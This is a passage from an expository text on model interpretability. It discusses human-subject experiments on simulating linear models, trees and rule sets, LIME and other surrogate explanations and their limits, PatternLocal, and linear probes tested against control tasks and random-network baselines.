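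Logistic regression and the network did not differ significantly on the first task. Participants did the same kind of multiplication and addition with both displays, though the network needed more of it, and some people spent over 30 minutes on it. For the regression, participants also had to put the total into the formula for the S-shaped curve, using a search engine as a calculator, and answer yes if the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so anyone who knows logistic regression could have stopped after the addition.

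Slack and colleagues compared different kinds of model by counting the operations a computer performs for one prediction. In their example decision tree, a prediction that takes five questions needs 17 operations and one that takes ten needs 32. Participants took longer as the count rose. They also made more mistakes on trees, but their accuracy on the other two kinds of model showed no clear trend. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only the largest neural networks needed that many, so the difficulty could come from the type of model rather than the number of operations.

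The operation count measures the effort of following one case, not the size of the whole model, so a large tree can score as well as a much smaller one.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a task much like the letting agency's. In total, 3,800 lay participants estimated the sale prices of flats in one neighbourhood of New York City with the help of a linear model. In the first three experiments, some participants were given a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others a model with eight. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. On ordinary flats, all versions gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

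In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before they saw it. People who saw the two-feature model's weights came closest. People who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Eight is within Rudin's limit for what people can hold in mind, but people apparently struggle to calculate with that many weights.

People can also learn a very small model from examples. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who could see the two-feature model gave price estimates close to the model's before seeing its prediction for that flat. They probably remembered its weights of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

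### Which kinds of complexity matter

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied the form of decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. The rules described imaginary aliens' food preferences in one setting and their medical treatment in another, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions.

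They measured the time people needed for correct answers:

- Each additional rule added about one second, in sets of two to ten rules. Each additional term in a rule's output added about two.
- Each new intermediate concept added about six seconds. An intermediate concept is a named combination of inputs. For example, the agency could define "well connected" as "within 3 kilometres of the centre or next to a station" and use the term in its rules.
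- Repeating the same inputs in several rules had no significant effect.

The evidence on length is a little unclear because the paper's text reports a significant effect only in the food setting, while its results table shows stronger evidence in the medical setting. None of the three kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably showed up as extra time.

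People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when an intermediate concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rule included the definition itself. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to help. A reader who sees "well connected" has to look up the definition, and the participants saw each concept only briefly. The researchers suggest testing whether familiar or frequently used concepts give a different result. Teachers who preferred "participation" to raw viewing hours already had a use for that concept.

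Formulas show a similar pattern. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online quiz about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output or its graph. Others asked how it behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it can become negative. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted a linear model to the result, in per cent:

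score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × directly nested non-arithmetic operations

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. The rent formula has three variables, four constants and six operations, which gives it a score of 73.5. Adding another feature with its own weight would lower the score by 1.8 points. Replacing distance with its square root would lower it by 4.1 points, so one unfamiliar function lowers the score more than two extra features do.

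This model has the weaknesses of other linear models. Longer formulas nearly always have more operations, so the separate weights of −0.2 and −0.5 mean little. The model also accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores. The quiz contained no long formulas.

Developers who limit only the number of nodes or rules may therefore be limiting the wrong thing. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* warns that equating comprehensibility with size can produce models too simple to be accurate or comprehensible. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people sometimes found larger models easier to understand.

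### When people do as well with a black box

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found no advantage for models labelled interpretable. They compared two such models with two black boxes, using real data on Portuguese students at risk of failing and house prices in King County, Washington. Participants read a student's or house's profile and predicted how the model would classify it. In a second task, they named the feature that contributed most to the model's output. Scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups of models, and the best results on both tasks came from people working with black boxes.

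This doesn't show that the two groups were equal. Each had 160 observations per dataset. If each observation was one right-or-wrong answer and about half were right, the study could easily have missed a difference of up to about 11 percentage points. Participants may also have relied on general knowledge, since most people don't need to study a model to expect that a struggling student is at risk. Slack and colleagues had ruled this out by using meaningless features, so their participants had to read the model. Bell and colleagues were instead interested in whether people understand what a model does, however they manage it.

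Bell and colleagues also found that the tree diagram encouraged many participants to choose the feature at the root as the most important one, whether or not it was, despite detailed instructions. Everybody starts reading at the root, but its condition may not be needed to guarantee the prediction, as the redundant paths in larger trees show.

### Saying what happens if an input changes

Slack and colleagues' participants did better here with trees than with linear models, by 77% to 62%. Linear models should have had the advantage, because a given change always has the same effect on the total, whereas a reader of a tree has to trace the new case from the top. One reason for the result may be that the regression gave a yes-or-no answer, so participants had to work out both how much the total changed and whether it crossed the cutoff. With a tree, they only had to follow the diagram again.

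Lage and colleagues asked participants whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed. Participants took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer this than to predict an output, and in most of the experiments they made significantly more mistakes. Slack and colleagues' participants spent much less time on the changed case than on the original. They had just worked through the original and could still see their calculations, while Lage and colleagues' participants had to consider a new alien both before and after the change.

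A rejected applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision is usually more like Lage and colleagues' participants, because the applicant has to compare two cases using an unfamiliar model. A display that showed the original case already worked out would leave the applicant less to do.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Transparency should help people catch a model's mistakes. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000.

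In the first experiment, people who had the model's help priced this flat higher than people without a model. Those who could see the weights corrected its estimate less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match typical American ones, gave the same result. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's estimate.

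Visible weights did not make large errors harder to notice in the third experiment, in which participants priced every flat themselves before they saw the model. The harm returned in the fourth, where participants saw the model's prediction first, but it disappeared when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. A simple warning, or making one's own estimate first, may therefore be enough to prevent it.

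Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the bathrooms. The effect of the warning fits this explanation. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which has very few numbers, and in the earlier experiments the number of features had not strongly affected whether people noticed errors. Another possibility, which they didn't test, is that people accept a strange price more readily when they can see where it comes from.

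Although the visible weights hindered people who were trying to price a flat, they helped the researchers find the model's weak point. The researchers saw the large weight on bathrooms, realised that the model would overprice flats with too many, and built their test cases accordingly. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

Trained professionals don't always find the faults they look for. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six used additive models with plots of their curves, and the other five used SHAP plots of a more complex model. The researchers had added common faults to the data and asked questions related to each one.

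| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under several names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, possibly unsuitable for current use | 10 of 11 |
| Improvements to suggest from 20 misclassified cases | 8 of 11 |

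The false ages made predictions spike at 38, much like the drop at 332 in the intensive-care model. Most participants missed the spike, even though the researchers had asked them directly about age and income. They did well on the question about the 1994 data, but a data scientist could answer it without looking at a plot.

The counts combine both tools, so they don't show how the additive models did on their own. Kaur and colleagues, who also surveyed 197 data scientists, report that people trusted both tools too much, some because the tools produced plots and were publicly available. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, and participants tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious. Some accepted explanations that the researchers had deliberately made nonsensical, though more experienced data scientists did so less often.

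### Making better decisions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people estimated the prices of ordinary flats better with a model's help than without it. The visible two-feature model was no more helpful than the hidden eight-feature one. Being able to simulate the model didn't make participants more willing to follow its estimates, even though in every version they would have done better on average to copy the estimate than to adjust it.

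The third experiment checked this with a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, sees the model's prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, the weight given to the prediction is 0.5. The average weight didn't differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Whether participants believed the hidden predictions came from a model or a human expert also made no significant difference.

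How much people said they trusted a model was a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in the visible two-feature model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but followed it no more closely. The second experiment didn't reproduce this difference in confidence. An organisation that asks its staff whether they trust a new model may therefore learn little about how they will use it.

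People given the visible eight-feature model strayed furthest from the model's estimates and made the largest errors on ordinary flats. This finding comes from an unplanned analysis, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments. One of the eight weights may have added to the confusion. It subtracted money for each additional room, to correct for the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. A reader could easily take that for a mistake, which is the same difficulty that suppressors cause.

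Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers warn users about unusual cases, let them make their own estimate first, and hide the weights until users ask for them. Their fourth experiment supports the warning, and their third is consistent with asking for an estimate first. They didn't test hiding the weights until users ask for them.

### What these experiments can show

Most participants were lay people who spent less than an hour with a model they would never use again. Their results are a suitable guide to what a tenant or a rejected applicant can do with a printout, but probably underestimate what a doctor who uses the same score every day can do with it. The strict selection in Lage and colleagues' study raised measured performance, because it excluded most of the people who found rules hard to follow.

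The models were also small. Slack and colleagues had planned to include data with ten features, but dropped it after a pilot because people took too long. The experiments can therefore show that people have difficulty even with few features, but not how they cope with a scorecard of 30 characteristics or a regression with 400. Participants also made no real decisions about patients, loans or defendants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for other models, users and fields.

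Slack and colleagues treat their tasks as a minimum. A defence lawyer who can't recalculate a client's risk score, or say how it would change with one fewer prior offence, can hardly challenge it. Even doing both wouldn't show the lawyer whether the score is right.

### Properties of the model or needs of the reader

Räz thinks that linear models and small trees have properties that make them understandable. Barbiero and colleagues instead define interpretability in relation to a particular user, and Merry and colleagues informally require that an explanation be useful to its audience. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also focus on the user, saying that interpretability should be "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's intuition".

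The experiments give Räz considerable support on predicting outputs. Lage and colleagues found similar effects of complexity in both settings and across all three of their tasks. In Slack and colleagues' study, the trees were easier than the regressions, and the regressions were easier than the networks when both tasks were counted. Such regularities would be surprising if interpretability depended entirely on the reader.

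The model's properties explain much less about whether people notice errors or make better decisions. One red message removed the disadvantage of visible weights without changing the model, so a theory based only on the function the model computes can't account for the effect.

Räz's defenders could reply that his account concerns readers with suitable training, while most of these participants had none. That is a fair objection, and the experiments can't settle it because none of them compared trained and untrained readers on the same model and task. Virgolin and colleagues asked respondents about their expertise but had too few of them, too unevenly distributed, to analyse the groups separately. The best evidence on trained readers is that most of Kaur and colleagues' 11 data scientists missed four of the six problems. They may well have understood each curve as a function and failed only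 to connect it to the data. In Räz's terms, they would then have had understanding of the model but not understanding with the model, which their job required.

People in an organisation often rely on a model that someone else has read for them. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability (2020)*, a study of industry practitioners, describes interpretability as cooperative, with data scientists using plots to explain a model to operations staff, who pass the message on. One practitioner reported that teams further from development, such as public relations, accepted a model's limitations more easily once interpretability had led them to trust it. If the data scientist misreads a plot, everyone who receives the explanation may trust the model for a reason that isn't true.

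## Simple models as explanations of complex ones

An organisation that wants the accuracy of a complex model can use that model to make predictions and a simple model to explain them. A developer fits the simple model, called a *surrogate model*, to the complex model's outputs instead of to the original data. The surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match the complex model's. If the letting agency replaced its formula with a deep network, it could fit a linear formula to the network's predicted rents and show tenants that formula.

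### A linear model for one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the best-known ways to build a surrogate. It explains one prediction at a time and needs no access to the inside of the complex model:

1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. The complex model may use quite different features.
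2. Make many altered copies of the case by leaving out parts at random. A patch that is left out turns grey.
3. Ask the complex model for its prediction on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
5. Fit a linear model to these predictions. Lasso picks at most K parts, and least squares then sets their weights.

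In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the complex model, z is an altered copy of the input x, z′ records which parts of the input are still present in z, and πₓ(z) is a weight based on how close z is to x. Ω penalises complexity in the simple model. In LIME's linear version, Ω is zero if the simple model uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more.

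For example, a hypothetical network rates how positive a review is, from 0 to 1. It gives "not bad" 0.8, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting linear model is 0.3 + 0.3 × not + 0 × bad. The word "bad" gets zero weight because it lowers the rating by 0.4 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is present. The linear model also rates the full text 0.6 instead of 0.8.

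Even so, rough explanations can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. It was right only 57% of the time on websites collected separately. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the posts (89%) but better on the websites (69%). Most of the online workers who saw explanations of both classifiers chose the one that did better on the websites.

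In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to label any animal in snow a wolf and any other animal a husky. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a clue the classifier might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

### A tree for a ship's controller

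A global surrogate describes the whole complex model. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) presents one for a neural network that docks a ship in a simulated harbour. The network uses nine inputs, such as the ship's speed and its distance from the berth, to set the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them.

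The surrogate is a linear model tree, which splits inputs by yes-or-no tests like an ordinary decision tree but has linear formulas at its leaves. The researchers fitted a first tree to the network's outputs on random inputs. They then used the tree to steer the ship and collected more data from the runs that failed, to cover more of the difficult situations.

In 1,000 simulated dockings, the tree's average error was 7.6% to 9.3% of a control's range, depending on the control. When the tree steered by itself, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network did. In the runs where only the tree failed, the two usually steered similarly until the end. They differed most in the runs where the network failed.

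The tree has 681 leaves, each reached after 5 to 15 questions. Gjærum and colleagues say that in practice it is decomposable but not simulatable. If every leaf has five formulas, each with nine weights and a constant, the tree contains about 34,000 numbers, compared with about 166,000 in the network. A person can still follow one decision, which takes at most 15 questions and five short formulas.

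To explain a decision, Gjærum and colleagues multiply each input by its weight in the leaf and divide by the sum of the absolute products. These scores leave out the questions that led to the leaf, which they acknowledge are relevant. The scores also depend on where each input's zero is set. Near the berth, the nearest obstacle gets the highest score and the distance from the berth gets a low one. The researchers consider this correct because the distance hardly changes there. But the distance is also close to zero there, so its score could be small even if its weight were large.

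### What a surrogate inherits

Explaining a complex model with a simple one, called a surrogate, assumes that the simple one needs no explanation. Surrogates therefore have the same weaknesses as other simple models, even when they reproduce the complex model's predictions exactly.

If a complex model relies on a suppressor variable, a surrogate with perfect fidelity also gives that variable a weight, and readers can misinterpret that weight just as they can in an ordinary linear model.

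A surrogate also depends on the features someone chose for it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of which image patches are present or absent can't explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image. LIME also uses lasso, which chooses arbitrarily between equally informative features.

Ribeiro and colleagues, like Lipton, don't expect anyone to understand a linear model with hundreds or thousands of contributing features. LIME limits an explanation to K parts, which keeps it short but leaves out whatever the other parts contribute.

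### What the approximation leaves out

A surrogate can also misdescribe the complex model. Suppose the complex model is f = x₁·x₂, and the samples vary both features independently and evenly around the case (a, b). The best linear description then gives x₁ a weight of b and x₂ a weight of a.

Both weights are therefore zero around (0, 0), although the two features together completely determine the output. Around (1, 0), x₂ has a weight of 1 and x₁ has a weight of 0. These weights describe the effect of small changes well, but x₂ has a weight of 1 only because x₁ is 1. If x₁ were 0, changing x₂ would not affect the output.

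A fidelity score may not reveal the difference between these cases, depending on what it measures. If the samples have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature, the surrogate's typical error is 0.01 at both points, but it explains 99% of the output's variation at (1, 0) and 0% at (0, 0).

The explanation also depends on how wide the neighbourhood is. The agency's tree predicts 820 euros for the 60-square-metre flat and 600 euros if the area drops to 50 or less. A surrogate fitted to areas between 55 and 65 square metres gives area no weight. One fitted to areas spread evenly between 40 and 80 gives it a weight of about 6 euros per square metre. Each surrogate describes the tree correctly over its own range, and nothing in the tree determines which range to use.

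LIME's random sampling adds more uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The samples may also be unrealistic, such as a ten-room flat of 20 square metres. A complex model's behaviour on such inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. Gjærum and colleagues cite research showing that a developer can exploit this to hide a classifier's bias from LIME.

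### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. If it were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which inputs those are has no reason to trust it.

Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can match the black box's outputs while using different features. Her example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The news organisation fitted a linear model that depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

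Her first argument assumes that an explanation has to copy the whole model, but a sufficient reason doesn't. For example, "Any input with x₄ = 1 gets a yes" can be exactly true of a model without covering other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise accept that an explanation usually has to describe the model completely to be completely faithful. They ask only that it be accurate near the case being explained, and propose estimating its fidelity there and showing users the result.

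Users can also compare the surrogate's output with the original model's in each case, because whoever runs the surrogate also has the original. Gjærum and colleagues suggest alerting a supervisor when the outputs of the tree and the network differ. This could be valuable on a ship, since the outputs differ most when the network fails.

Rudin's point about features remains unanswered. If the number of rooms in the old contracts always rises in step with floor area, a surrogate that uses rooms can match a network that uses area on every contract, but it would mislead tenants into thinking they are paying for rooms. The agency would discover the mistake by running both models on a large one-room loft.

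*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this a general requirement. It treats every explanation as a surrogate for a system, used to answer certain questions about it. Researchers should state the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions. If several incompatible explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them or ask questions that distinguish between them, as in the loft example.

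How much Rudin's argument matters therefore depends on what the explanation is for. The students only had to notice that a classifier relied on snow, so a rough surrogate was enough. A defendant asking whether race affected a risk score needs to know which features the score uses, and a surrogate's agreement with the score can't establish that. If a simple model is just as accurate, a court can avoid the problem by using that model instead.

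### Correcting a surrogate for suppressors

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to fix one of the inherited weaknesses. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a local surrogate such as LIME's. It then applies the idea behind activation patterns to real training cases near the one in question. The score for each feature is

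covariance of the feature with the surrogate's output ÷ (variance of that output + λ)

where closer cases count more and λ keeps the result stable when data are scarce. The method uses the surrogate's output and not the true label, because the true label would explain the task instead of the model.

Their small example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label depends on whether the signals have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁·s₂. When s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3, the local weights of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are in the ratio 3 : 1 : −2, so the suppressor x₃ outranks x₂ in absolute size. PatternLocal changes the ratio to 3 : 1 : 0.

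This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving closer cases more weight changes them. If the signals and the disturbance follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the closeness weights follow a bell curve of the same width, the ratio becomes 4 : 2 : −1. In a very narrow neighbourhood, it returns to the original 3 : 1 : −2. The correction works best in a wide neighbourhood, where a linear approximation is usually less accurate. In the researchers' simulation, the score for x₃ was close to zero.

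They also tested PatternLocal on artificial images where they knew which pixels were relevant. It clearly outperformed other explanation methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, it still beat those methods but did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the classifier.

The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The table gives the average distance that each method's importance scores would have to move to coincide with the lesions, as a share of the largest distance in the image, so lower values are better.

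| Method | All regions | Only regions scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.158 |

With all regions included, PatternLocal barely beat LIME and did worse than the seven other methods tested. It came first only when Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring regions. They argue that this comparison is more realistic because people often look only at the most important regions. Even in this comparison, PatternLocal placed 83% of its importance outside the lesions, compared with 98% for LIME.

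PatternLocal may also have had an advantage in the tests because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and several other methods had none. The researchers tuned these settings on images for which they knew the right answer. A hospital explaining a real scan wouldn't have the right answers to tune with.

### Linear probes

Researchers also use simple models to study the inside of a network. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that uses a network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce) to predict a property of the network's input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can read out.

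A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use this information. For example, a probe that receives the floor area of the agency's flats could predict how many rooms they have, although the rent formula doesn't use the number of rooms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises earlier research as showing that probes detect what a network encodes, which may not be what it uses.

Some of the success may also come from the probe's own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy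 on the control task. In a hypothetical example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points. The second probe's result is better evidence about the network, even though its accuracy on parts of speech is slightly lower.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can read their weights.

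*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same label in a control task, so the control may be too easy to memorise for a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort it needs.

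Later researchers have adapted the controls to their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting one of a language model's internal states will work. States from early in a chain of reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they were detecting more than position.

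### Explanations of untrained networks

The "dead salmon" in the title of the 2025 paper refers to a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for making many comparisons.

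The paper looks for similar results in AI research by applying explanation methods to networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any explanation of what they have learned must be false. Earlier studies had found plausible image heat maps, successful probes and apparently meaningful internal features in random networks.

Probes can succeed on random networks because random mixing often preserves information. Suppose two neurons compute 2 × area + distance and area − distance. Nobody trained them to represent area, but their sum is 3 × area, so a linear probe can recover it exactly.

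The paper proposes comparing a probe on a trained network with probes on many random networks of the same design. If there are B random networks, the p-value (roughly, the probability of such a good result if training made no difference) is

(1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the results for three properties were:

| Property | Trained network | Layers that beat the random networks |
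|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | none |
| Part of speech | BERT | middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | final layers |

BERT and Pythia-160m are small language models. On film reviews, every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but the random networks also did well enough that the test couldn't confirm that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. A researcher who compared BERT only with guessing would have concluded that it had. The test didn't disprove this either, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

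For place names, the random versions kept the trained model's initial representation of each word and randomised only the layers after it. The initial representation alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Training these layers therefore helped, but most of what the probe found was already in the initial representation.

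Comparisons like these take little compute for small networks, and 20 random versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. They show whether training made a property easier to read out, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. This test can still miss a pathway the network normally uses, because networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same output. If researchers disable one and another takes over, the output stays the same.
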